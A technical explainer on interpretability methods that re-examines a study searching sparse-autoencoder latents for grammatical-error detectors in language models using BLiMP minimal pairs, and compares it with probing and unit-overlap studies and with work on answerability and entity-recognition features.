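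The researcher can start at u = 1 and increase it until a test fails, without further correction. If the latent really works on six phenomena, the researcher can overstate the number only by rejecting the null hypothesis for u = 7, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The test gives a lower limit on the number of phenomena but doesn't identify which ones. Identifying a particular phenomenon requires a separate test with its own correction. Before seeing the p-values, the researcher should also decide how large u must be to support a claim about the whole class, such as that a latent represents grammaticality in general.

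## A complete example: features for ungrammatical sentences

A language model will usually give "These casseroles disgust Kayla" a higher probability than "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Hardy and Padó tested one possible explanation, that the model contains latents that fire when it reads a grammatical error and then lower the probability of the sentence. They required these latents to meet three criteria at once, for 13 kinds of error in six models, and almost none did. But their published averages show that one of the criteria measured the wrong quantity, so some of the failures aren't the evidence against this explanation that they seem to be.

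### The hypothesis of violation detectors

The hypothesis builds on a theory of how text comes about. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, assume that a writer starts with a message m and expresses it either according to the rules of grammar (G = 1) or with an error (G = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

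A grammatical sentence can therefore be improbable because few people would want to express its message. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. When Hu and colleagues pooled unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, none of the probability scores they tried separated them with a ROC-AUC above 0.75. Yet the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs, where both sentences express nearly the same message and differ mainly in G.

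Hardy and Padó looked for the part of a model that corresponds to G. The theory doesn't guarantee that there is one, because G is part of the process that produces the text. A model could learn the right probabilities, including a high one for a plural verb after "these casseroles", without containing anything that detects errors. The existence of violation detectors is therefore a further claim about the model's mechanism.

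### The BLiMP sentence pairs

The test sentences come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Each set isolates one contrast, and together the sets cover 12 broader phenomena. The accuracy figures below give the share of pairs in which GPT-2 large assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

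| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 93.3% |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 84.1% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 81.3% |
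| Negative polarity items (NPIs) | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% |

NPIs are words such as "ever" and "any", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby. Islands are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of.

Hardy and Padó count 13 phenomena, and so do some other papers, including *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024). The extra one is s-selection, the restrictions on the kind of noun that can go with a verb. It probably corresponds to two sets that Warstadt and colleagues list under argument structure, with contrasts such as "Danielle visited Irene" and "The eye visited Irene".

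To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates because they often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The two sentences in a pair are usually equally implausible, so the implausibility has little effect on a comparison between them. It matters more when searching for latents, because a latent for strange text could be active on both sentences.

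### Selecting and ablating the latents

The six models are GPT-2 small, three sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters) and two of Qwen3.5 (2 billion and 9 billion). Hardy and Padó used public autoencoders at four layers of each model, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. They split BLiMP 80:20 into a validation set and a test set. They used the validation set for choices such as the number of latents to ablate.

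To rank the latents in a layer, they calculated a *sensitivity score* for each latent j:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_{i,t,j}^{\text{bad}} - z_{i,t,j}^{\text{good}}\right)$$

N is the number of pairs, T is the number of tokens in a sentence, and z is the latent's activation at token t of the ungrammatical ("bad") or grammatical ("good") sentence. If a latent has activations of 0, 0, 0, 6 and 1 on an ungrammatical sentence and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 on its grammatical counterpart, that pair contributes (6 − 1)/5 = 1. The k latents with the highest scores are the candidates. For GPT-2, the detailed results use k = 15.

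For each sentence and layer, the researchers then ran the model three times. The baseline run included the autoencoder but left its latents unchanged. The targeted run set all k candidates to zero. The control run instead zeroed k latents chosen at random from the non-candidates with nonzero scores.

The score is a plain difference of means, so it favours latents with large activations. It also doesn't separate the error from the word that creates it. In the NPI example, "ever" occurs only in the ungrammatical sentence, so a latent for the word "ever" would get a positive score. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) guards against this kind of confound in probe training by subtracting each token's average activation vector wherever that token occurs, so that the identity of the word can't explain the result.

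### The three criteria

Let ℓ(x) be the log-likelihood of a sentence, meaning the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and ℓ′(x) the same quantity after ablation. Hardy and Padó calculate three numbers for each pair:

$$M_{\text{bad}} = \ell'(x_{\text{bad}}) - \ell(x_{\text{bad}})$$

$$M_{\text{good}} = \ell'(x_{\text{good}}) - \ell(x_{\text{good}})$$

$$M_{\text{pref}} = \ell'(x_{\text{bad}}) - \ell'(x_{\text{good}})$$

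A bar over one of these quantities means its average over all pairs for a phenomenon, and "ctrl" marks its value for the random latents. The criteria are as follows.

- **F1, causal effect on violations.** Ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, so M̄_bad > 0, and M_bad is significantly larger than M_bad^ctrl.
- **F2, stability of non-violations.** Grammatical sentences hardly change, so |M̄_good| < 0.05, and M_good does not differ significantly from M_good^ctrl.
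- **F3, preferential effect on violations.** Ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more, which the researchers test by requiring M̄_pref > 0 and M_pref significantly larger than M_pref^ctrl.

All comparisons with the control use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The significance level is 0.00025, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of layers. A phenomenon counts as confirmed only if all three criteria hold in the same layer.

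The criteria cover necessity and selectivity but not sufficiency. Hardy and Padó did not test whether artificially activating a latent in a grammatical sentence makes the following words less likely, as it should if the latent signals errors. They also did not test hard negatives. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was very improbable when he wrote it, so similar sentences could help distinguish a latent for errors from one for unusual text.

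### The published results

The next table shows how many of the 13 phenomena passed in at least one layer. The first number in each cell is how many also passed the statistical test, and the second is the total that met the condition on the average. The last column, which gives totals across the six models, is not in the original table.

| Criteria | GPT-2 | Gemma 270M | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 9B | Sum, out of 78 |
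|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9/11 | 13/13 | 13/13 | 8/8 | 10/10 | 6/6 | 59/61 |
| F2 | 6/6 | 0/4 | 1/2 | 4/4 | 0/1 | 1/2 | 12/19 |
| F3 | 5/10 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 4/8 | 3/9 | 15/30 |
| F1 and F2 | 2/4 | 0/3 | 1/1 | 3/4 | 0/1 | 1/2 | 7/15 |
| F1 and F3 | 4/6 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 11/15 |
| F2 and F3 | 2/3 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 2/5 |
| All three | 1/2 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 1/4 |

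F1 passes in about three-quarters of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, but F2 and F3 pass less often. All three hold with statistical significance only once, for a phenomenon on GPT-2 that Hardy and Padó do not name. This could be a coincidence. If passes on the three criteria were unrelated within each model, we would expect about two joint passes from the counts above, or somewhat fewer because all three must occur in the same layer.

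Hardy and Padó conclude that the models have information relevant to grammatical errors but that it isn't cleanly separable from more general information about sentences. They also report that no latent is consistently shared across all the phenomena.

### Three explanations for the failures

The researchers suggest that the sensitivity score may have missed the right latents, that the autoencoders may not have isolated them, or that the relevant features may be spread over several layers.

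The way language models work provides a strong argument for the first explanation. A model assigns a probability to each word before processing that word as input. In "Many girls insulted herself", the probability of "herself" depends on the activations at "insulted" and earlier. These activations are identical in both sentences of the pair, so they cancel out in the sensitivity score. The score therefore omits the contribution of latents that raise the probability of "themselves".

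A latent that detects the error can fire no earlier than "herself". By then the model has already assigned "herself" a low probability, and only the full stop remains to be predicted, so ablating even a perfect violation detector would barely change the likelihood of the sentence. Such a detector can do better on F1 when the error comes early, as in "Aaron broken the unicycle", because ablating it can affect the model's predictions for the words after the error.

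With other pairs, a latent that has nothing to do with errors could pass all three criteria. Warstadt and colleagues describe pairs such as "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eats mice", where the first difference comes before the word that reveals the error. A latent for plural subjects would fire on "cats" but not on "mice", so it would fire only in the ungrammatical sentence. Removing it would make "eats" more likely after "cats" and leave the grammatical sentence unchanged. Adding pairs such as "The cats eat mice" and "The cat eat mice" would expose this, because the latent would fire in the grammatical sentence instead.

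One remedy is to score latents separately at the word that creates the error and before it. Li and Kim could locate this word in 40 of the 67 BLiMP sets. They use the token just before it as a control because the sentences don't yet differ in grammaticality at that point.

The second explanation includes feature absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a more general one. Li and Kim report that probes on the original activations find a grammaticality signal that generalises across many phenomena, which supports the idea that the autoencoders miss something. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to assign probabilities, so their result doesn't show that a detector exists.

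The experiment can't test the third explanation because the researchers ablated one layer at a time, and redundant latents in another layer could hide the effect. Testing it would require ablating candidates in several layers together and comparing the result with ablating the same number of random latents.

### Recalculating the third criterion

For F3, Hardy and Padó intended to measure whether ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. They introduce all three quantities as changes from the baseline, but M_pref is the difference between the two sentences after ablation. It includes any difference that was already there:

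$$M_{\text{pref}} = \underbrace{\left[\ell(x_{\text{bad}}) - \ell(x_{\text{good}})\right]}_{\text{difference before ablation}} + \underbrace{\left(M_{\text{bad}} - M_{\text{good}}\right)}_{\text{change caused by ablation}}$$

Subtracting (M_bad − M_good) from M_pref therefore gives the starting difference, which is negative if the model prefers the grammatical sentences. The paper's second table gives the averages needed to calculate this for GPT-2. The table below adds "before" and "change" columns, calculated from those averages, and its other columns are the published values, rounded.

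| Phenomenon | M_bad | M_good | Before | Change | After (M_pref) | Published F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.263 | 0.229 | −0.155 | 0.034 | −0.121 | Fail |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 0.185 | 0.046 | −0.661 | 0.140 | −0.521 | Fail |
| Anaphor agreement | −0.170 | −0.211 | −3.815 | 0.041 | −3.775 | Fail |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 0.594 | 0.204 | −0.084 | 0.391 | 0.307 | Pass |
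| Island effects | −0.796 | −0.735 | 0.066 | −0.062 | 0.004 | Pass |
| NPI licensing | 0.247 | 0.170 | 3.819 | 0.076 | 3.896 | Pass |
| Argument structure | −0.019 | −0.025 | 0.122 | 0.006 | 0.128 | Pass |
| S-selection | 0.426 | 0.216 | 0.767 | 0.210 | 0.977 | Pass |
| Control and raising | 0.022 | −0.088 | 3.066 | 0.110 | 3.176 | Pass |
| Binding | 0.094 | 0.083 | unclear | 0.011 | −1.036 | Fail |
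| Ellipsis | 0.379 | 0.294 | −3.440 | 0.085 | −3.355 | Fail |
| Quantifiers | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.220 | 0.310 | 0.530 | Pass |
| Irregular forms | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.686 | 0.069 | 0.755 | Pass |

The published control figures provide a check on this arithmetic. The targeted and random ablations start from the same model and sentences, so both should give the same starting difference. The two values agree to within 0.0001 for 12 of the 13 phenomena. For binding, the targeted figures give −1.047 and the control figures give +0.058, so at least one published number in that row must be wrong.

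The phenomena published as passes are exactly those with a positive value in the "after" column. Seven of the eight had a positive difference before ablation, so an edit that did nothing would also have passed on those seven. Ablation changed the sign of the difference only for filler-gap dependencies. Island effects pass even though ablation lowered their difference by 0.06.

Anaphor agreement had almost no chance of passing. Before ablation, GPT-2 prefers the grammatical sentence by about 3.8 on average, which corresponds to a probability about 45 times as high. Ablation would have to reverse that preference, but the largest change for any phenomenon is 0.39. Even a latent responsible for the entire preference would fail, because removing it would bring the difference to zero and F3 requires it to be strictly positive.

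The other half of F3 doesn't have this problem, because the starting difference cancels out when M_pref is compared with its control value. If "change" replaces "after" in the first half, all 13 phenomena except island effects have the right sign. Five phenomena passed both halves in the published table, and determiner-noun agreement now does too. Binding might also pass, since its published comparison is marked as significant and its change is positive, but its figures are inconsistent.

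Some of the starting differences are hard to believe. For NPIs, GPT-2 appears to favour the ungrammatical sentences by an average of 3.8. Yet GPT-2 large gets 78.9% of the NPI pairs right, and Warstadt and colleagues found that accuracy on each phenomenon varied little between the four sizes of GPT-2. If the small model also gets about 79% right, then on the other 21% it would have to favour the ungrammatical sentence by an average of at least 3.8/0.21, or about 18. That is a probability ratio of more than 60 million, often between sentences that differ by one word. Inserting the autoencoder may have changed the baseline, a few extreme sentences may dominate the average, or the calculation may contain an error. The log-likelihoods of the individual sentences would show which.

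### Auditing the second criterion

F2 fails for every phenomenon in the GPT-2 table. For ten of them, the average change in grammatical sentences exceeds the 0.05 tolerance. For the other three, the change is within the tolerance (0.046 for determiner-noun agreement, −0.025 for argument structure and 0.016 for irregular forms), and F2 fails only because the change differs significantly from that in the control.

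For irregular forms, the candidates' failure on the side-effect test makes little sense, because their average side effect was smaller than that of the random latents. Ablating the candidates changed grammatical sentences by an average of 0.016, compared with 0.029 for random latents.

For island effects, ablation lowered the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.01 in the control, but the difference was not significant in the rank test. The large average may come from a minority of sentences, which have limited influence on ranks.

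F2's fixed tolerance of 0.05 is also stricter for some phenomena than for others, relative to the main effect. In control and raising, the candidates pass F1 with an increase of only 0.022 on ungrammatical sentences, so F2 would treat a change twice that size as negligible. For filler-gap dependencies, 0.05 is less than a tenth of the main effect.

For the second table, Hardy and Padó chose the layer in which each phenomenon met the most criteria, which favours lucky results. Under that rule, the GPT-2 phenomenon that met all three criteria in the first table should also meet all three in the second, and it doesn't. Hardy and Padó attribute the differences in the counts to the change in the selection rule, but choosing the layer with the most passes can't replace a layer that meets all three criteria with one that meets fewer.

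The best layer is layer 10 in eight of the 13 cases and layer 7 in the other five. Layer 10 is the deepest of the four they tested in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, yet they also describe the best layers as concentrated in the middle of the network. The rule for choosing these layers used the faulty version of F3, so correcting F3 could change which layers are chosen as well as the verdicts.

### F2 and F3 as they should be tested

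F3 should use the change in the difference between the two sentences. For each pair i, let

$$D_i = M_{i,\text{bad}} - M_{i,\text{good}}$$

A phenomenon would pass if the average of D were significantly above zero and significantly larger than in the control. The researcher could also require a minimum size, such as a quarter of the model's starting preference, calculated only on pairs where the model initially prefers the grammatical sentence, since the other pairs have no such preference for an ablation to remove.

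F2 should become an equivalence test of whether the average of M_good lies within a margin δ fixed in advance, instead of requiring that M_good not differ significantly from the control.

With δ = 0.05, ten phenomena would still fail at the layers in the GPT-2 table, because their averages lie outside the margin. Argument structure could pass F2 but fails F1. That leaves two phenomena that might pass all three criteria:

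- **Determiner-noun agreement** passes F1 and the corrected F3 with significance. Its M_good of 0.0457 is so close to the margin that it would pass F2 only if the standard error were below about 0.0026.
- **Irregular forms** would pass F2 with a standard error of up to about 0.021, and they pass F3. But the comparison with the control for F1 was not significant at 0.00025.

Hardy and Padó don't publish standard errors, so neither case can be settled from the table.

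### Which conclusions survive

Ablating the candidates usually makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and this finding doesn't depend on the faulty criterion. But the effect may not be specific to grammar, because the control may be too weak. On GPT-2, ablating random latents changed the average log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by at most 0.07, whereas ablating the candidates changed it by up to 0.80. The sensitivity score favours latents with large activations, so ablating the candidates was probably a much larger edit than ablating random latents. A control matched for edit size would show how much this contributes to the difference.

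At the published layers, the candidates for most phenomena still noticeably affect grammatical sentences in GPT-2. F2 mostly failed even when Hardy and Padó ablated only the top latent, so the side effects don't come only from combining many latents.

The claim that the effects are often comparable on both kinds of sentence has less support. It fits subject-verb agreement, where the grammatical sentences gained 87% as much as the ungrammatical ones. But the ungrammatical sentences gained about three times as much as the grammatical ones for filler-gap dependencies and quantifiers, four times as much for determiner-noun agreement, and five times as much for irregular forms. On GPT-2, several groups of candidates therefore affect ungrammatical sentences more strongly but still affect grammatical ones.

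For the other five models, the published F3 counts can't be corrected without the underlying averages. Each Gemma model passes F3 on just one phenomenon, but this could be because the models start with strong preferences for grammatical sentences. In Gemma 4B, three phenomena pass both F1 and F2 with significance in the same layer, and the wrong version of F3 may be the only reason none of them passes all three criteria.

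In the published table, only 7 of the 78 combinations pass both F1 and F2 with significance, so correcting F3 alone could raise the number of confirmed cases from one to at most seven. That would still be far from a violation detector that works across phenomena and models. Correcting F2 as well could add or remove cases, and estimating the result would require the log-likelihood of every sentence before and after ablation in all four layers.

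Testing the claim that no latent is shared by all the phenomena requires different data. Hardy and Padó don't publish the list of candidates for each phenomenon, so readers can't tell whether some latents appear in 12 of the 13 lists or whether the lists hardly overlap.

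## Whether a feature generalises across phenomena

A latent that passes every test on subject-verb agreement might detect only mismatched verbs. To call it a feature for ungrammatical sentences in general, a researcher has to show that it meets the same criteria on other phenomena, such as island effects, and that it doesn't respond to properties that often accompany errors, such as improbable wording. Hardy and Padó report that no latent is consistently shared across all the phenomena they studied, but two other studies that used BLiMP found signals that extend beyond a single phenomenon.

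### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. If a questionnaire and ratings by friends both measure sociability, the two sets of scores should agree, which is *convergent* evidence. Questionnaire scores for sociability should agree less with questionnaire scores for other traits, which is *discriminant* evidence. Without discriminant evidence, the agreement might come from something broader, such as a tendency to make a good impression.

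A grammaticality feature should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on phenomena that the researcher didn't use to find it (convergent evidence). It should not separate sentences that differ only in plausibility, truth or probability (discriminant evidence). A latent that fires on any odd sentence would do well on the first test but badly on the second.

### A direction for grammaticality

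Li and Kim looked for both kinds of evidence in 25 language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the difference between two averages. If μ₁ is the mean activation vector for grammatical sentences in the model's last layer and μ₀ is the mean for ungrammatical ones, then

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{grammatical} \iff \theta^\top x > 0$$

where x is the activation vector of a new sentence, after subtracting the average vector for the token at that position. The probe has no other fitted parameters, so it can't learn a complicated rule that happens to fit the data.

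They used the 40 BLiMP sets in which they could locate the word that creates the error. They fitted the probe on one set and tested it on another, for all 1,600 combinations. They did this separately at that word (the *critical word*), at the token before it, and at the final punctuation mark. Each probe used 1,600 sentences, and they repeated the fitting 100 times on different random samples.

For comparison, they fitted probes after shuffling the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". They counted a real probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than the shuffled-label probes and beat their average accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. They based that margin on their control position, the token before the critical word, where the accuracy of the real probes differed from that of the shuffled-label probes by between −2.6 and 1.7 points.

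A probe can meet this standard and still make many mistakes. Shuffled labels should give about 50% accuracy, so a probe with 56% accuracy can succeed. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes for English averaged 66.6%. This accuracy is good evidence that the activations contain information about grammaticality, but a latent that misclassified a third of sentences would fail a strict test of sensitivity or specificity.

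At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations ranged from 7.8% in the smallest model to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged 55.9% across models. The probes also worked when Li and Kim fitted them on a varied collection of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, so the result doesn't depend on fitting and testing with the same templates.

Leaving out combinations within the same phenomenon reduced the success rate by an average of only 2.2 points at the end of the sentence and 4.1 points at the critical word. Such combinations are a minority, so removing them can't change the overall rate much. If they made up 12% of all combinations, for example, a drop of 4.1 points would mean their success rate was about 34 points higher than that of the others.

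When the fitting and test sets came from the same phenomenon, probes were 14.0% more accurate at the critical word and 6.6% more accurate at the end of the sentence. Some of this advantage may come from similarities between the sentences, since accuracy was higher when the two sets had similar sentence lengths and vocabulary. After Li and Kim statistically controlled for those similarities, accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled probes.

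The discriminant evidence came from 26 datasets about other properties, including event plausibility, factual truth, and how easily a sentence evokes an image.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Successful probes |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical contrasts | Grammatical contrasts | 55.9% |
| Grammatical contrasts | Other properties | 11.2% |
| Other properties | Grammatical contrasts | 11.5% |

The probes therefore transfer much better within grammar than outside it, although they also transfer somewhat to other properties. Most of this unwanted transfer came from a few datasets.

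Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were tracking sentence probability. They refitted the probes on ungrammatical sentences that were unusually probable and grammatical sentences that were unusually improbable. A probe that relied on probability should have learned the wrong direction, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.

This test used the probability of the whole sentence. "Rachelle had bought that chairs" could be more probable than many grammatical sentences and still contain one very unexpected word, so the probes might be detecting local surprises. A second test makes that less likely. Every sentence in it, grammatical or not, contained an implausible combination of words, yet the probes were only 1.1 points less accurate. A probe that detected anything odd should have done much worse. A more direct test would use grammatical sentences with an unexpected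 word where the error usually occurs.

They also tried removing other properties from the probe. If φ is the direction that separates, say, true statements from false ones, the adjusted probe is

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta^\top\varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert^2}\,\varphi$$

Removing either the average direction for all 26 datasets or the single direction most similar to the probe hardly affected the probe's performance. In a check on the method, removing the average of 26 other grammaticality probes instead left the adjusted probes unable to detect errors.

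In the last experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese, using five models that had shown strong signals in the earlier experiments. Compared with probes fitted on the language they were tested on, the success rate fell only slightly in the two Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Some probes transferred in every model, so the languages may share a signal, but it isn't equally strong in every model.

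All these experiments test what a probe can read from the activations. Li and Kim did not edit the direction to find out whether the models use it.

### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied this question using individual units. Each unit is one entry of a layer's activation vector, taken without an autoencoder. GPT2-XL, one of their seven models, has 48 layers of 1,600 entries, or 76,800 units.

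One study recorded every unit's absolute activation at the last token of the sentences in each of BLiMP's 67 sets. For each set, it compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using a t-test and selected the 1% of units with the highest t-values. Selections made separately on two halves of a set shared between 63% and 95% of their units, whereas two random selections would share about 1%.

They then compared the units selected for different sets.

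| Units for | Compared with units for | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | Other determiner-noun sets | 68.9% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Other subject-verb sets | 40.3% |
| Anaphor agreement | Other anaphor sets | 23.1% |
| One kind of agreement | Other kinds of agreement | 15.3% to 23.2% |
| Agreement | Other grammatical phenomena | 5.7% to 8.2% |
| Agreement | Word substitutions without a grammatical error | 13.3% |

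Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models and that grammar as a whole is not. The last row weakens the first conclusion. For that row, they replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, then located the units that responded to the change. Agreement units overlapped more with these units than with those for other grammatical phenomena. Many agreement pairs also differ in a noun or verb, so some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may come from units that respond to changes in those words.

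No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, but one unit in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of them. Requiring all 67 would hide how widely such a unit responds. Statisticians developed the partial conjunction test for this kind of case.

The ablation results depend strongly on the ablation method. The researchers located units using half the sentence pairs, ablated those units, and measured how far the model's accuracy fell on the other half.

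| Units ablated | Replacement | Fall with located units | Fall with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 1% | Zero | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.9 points | 5.8 points |

The located units matter more in every row, but the difference is small in the last two. In the last row, the replacement seems to have been one average over all units and layers. That may be very unnatural for a particular unit, so the row is a poor test of what happens when each unit takes its own typical value. The effect also varied between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Leaving out Gemma and Mistral, the two models with the largest effects, reduces the average for the main experiment from 7.6 points to 3.9.

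Another difficulty is that the researchers located the units at the last token, which comes too late to affect the probability of any word in the sentence. The fall in accuracy must therefore come from the information these units carry at earlier tokens, which may not be the information that led the researchers to select them.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested the effect of ablating each set of units only on the phenomenon they had used to locate it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether units shared by subject-verb and anaphor agreement help the model with both, and the researchers leave that test to future work.

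In Gemma, the agreement units selected for English overlapped by 10.0% on average with those for Russian and by 2.2% with those for Chinese, so most of the units differed in both cases. Across 57 languages, the units for subject-verb agreement tended to overlap more between languages with similar syntax.

### How a general signal can exist without a shared latent

These findings are compatible with Hardy and Padó's negative result, as a small example shows. Suppose the average difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for phenomenon p is

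$$d_p = g + s_p$$

where g is the same for every phenomenon and has length 1, and sₚ is specific to one phenomenon and has length 2. All these directions are at right angles to each other.

A difference-of-means probe fitted on phenomenon 1 is g + s₁. Its dot product with d₁ is 1 + 4 = 5, and its dot product with d₂ is 1. If activations vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the probe will be right about 87% of the time on phenomenon 1 and 59% of the time on phenomenon 2. It would meet Li and Kim's standard for success on both, despite being much more accurate on phenomenon 1.

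A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations might have no latent for g. The sparsity penalty is lower for a single latent along g + s₁, with an activation of √5 (about 2.2), than for separate latents with activations of 1 and 2, which sum to 3. Each phenomenon would then have its own latent that includes g.

The most responsive units might not overlap either. Suppose the activation vector has 4,096 entries, g is spread evenly over all of them, and each sₚ is spread evenly over 40. Then g contributes about 0.016 to each entry, while sₚ contributes about 0.32 to each of its 40. The top 1% of units for a phenomenon would be those 40, and each phenomenon could have a completely different set.

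The studies can all be right about what they measured, because this model has a readable general signal but no shared latent and no overlap between the top units.

| Study | What it compares across phenomena | Evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Padó | Individual latents | Firing, and ablation of groups of latents | Three criteria in the same layer |
| Li and Kim | Directions | A probe can read the property | 5 points above shuffled labels |
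| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Sets containing 1% of units | Firing, and ablation within one phenomenon | More overlap or damage than the controls |

The example doesn't show that real models work this way. The model might use the general signal even though the autoencoder fails to isolate it, or the signal might be readable but have no effect on the model's output.

An experiment could separate these explanations by removing directions instead of latents. For each phenomenon, the researcher would fit a general direction on all the others, remove it from the activations, and measure the effect on the phenomenon left out. They would also remove the part specific to that phenomenon, first alone and then together with the general direction. They would use edits of the same size along other directions as controls, and measure selectivity with tests of plausibility and truth.

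If removing the general direction weakens the model's response to errors across phenomena, but removing any single latent does not, the dictionary has failed to capture that direction in one latent. If only removing the phenomenon-specific parts weakens the response, the general direction is probably a by-product. If removing either alone has little effect but removing both has a large one, the model encodes the information redundantly.

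A detector cannot fire before the wrong word appears, so the experiment should measure the probabilities of later words, or the model's answer when asked whether the sentence is correct. A similar experiment on the agreement units could ablate those shared by two kinds of agreement and test the model on a third kind, ablating an equal number of unshared units as a control.

### Answerability features

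The same difficulty arises outside grammar. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used a Gemma 2 chat model and autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at two of its layers. They chose latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions paired with passages that may or may not answer them.

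They then tested the latents on four other datasets. IDK has SQuAD-style questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The third has equations for the model to complete, some of which contain a variable with no stated value. The fourth has questions about the age of someone mentioned in an article, either a celebrity such as Gerard Butler or an unknown name such as Tania Scott.

On SQuAD, the best latents at the later layer had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe on the original activations. Several latents also did well on the equations. A few did well on IDK and the celebrity questions, but the top latents did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe didn't transfer reliably either, and did badly on the celebrity questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent.

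At the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. They conclude that the standard search can miss good features even when the dictionary contains them.

These latents may not all be features for answerability. A latent for variables without a value could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable equations, and a latent for unfamiliar names could do the same for the celebrity questions. Neither would need to represent whether a question has an answer. If every dataset has its own good latent, the model may recognise several kinds of missing information without representing what they have in common. A researcher could test this by measuring each dataset's best latent on all the other datasets.

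When Heindrich and colleagues chose latents using BoolQ instead, performance could be considerably worse. They note that its unanswerable examples pair questions with passages from similar examples, so they cover only one type of unanswerable question. A latent that detects only mismatched passages could therefore score as well on this data as one that detects unanswerable questions in general.

### Entity-recognition features

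A search can favour general latents by using several kinds of case from the start. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched this way for latents that indicate whether a model knows about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

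For latent j and entity type t, let f be the share of entities on which the latent fires at the last token of the name. They chose the known-entity latent by

$$j^* = \arg\max_j\ \min_t \left(f_{j,t}^{\text{known}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}\right)$$

and reversed the subtraction for the unknown-entity latent. The minimum makes the weakest type decide. A latent with differences of 0.9 for three types and 0.2 for the fourth scores 0.2, so it loses to one with 0.6 for all four. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

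The unknown-entity latent in the 2-billion-parameter model fires on made-up players and cities, on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and on the invented film title "20 Angry Men". It also fires more often on songs released after the model's training data ended, as the hypothesis predicts.

The search required latents to do well on all four types, so those results can't count as evidence that the latents generalise to new types. Ferrando and colleagues give examples of the latents firing on other types of entity. A stronger test would select latents using only players, films and cities, then measure them on songs.

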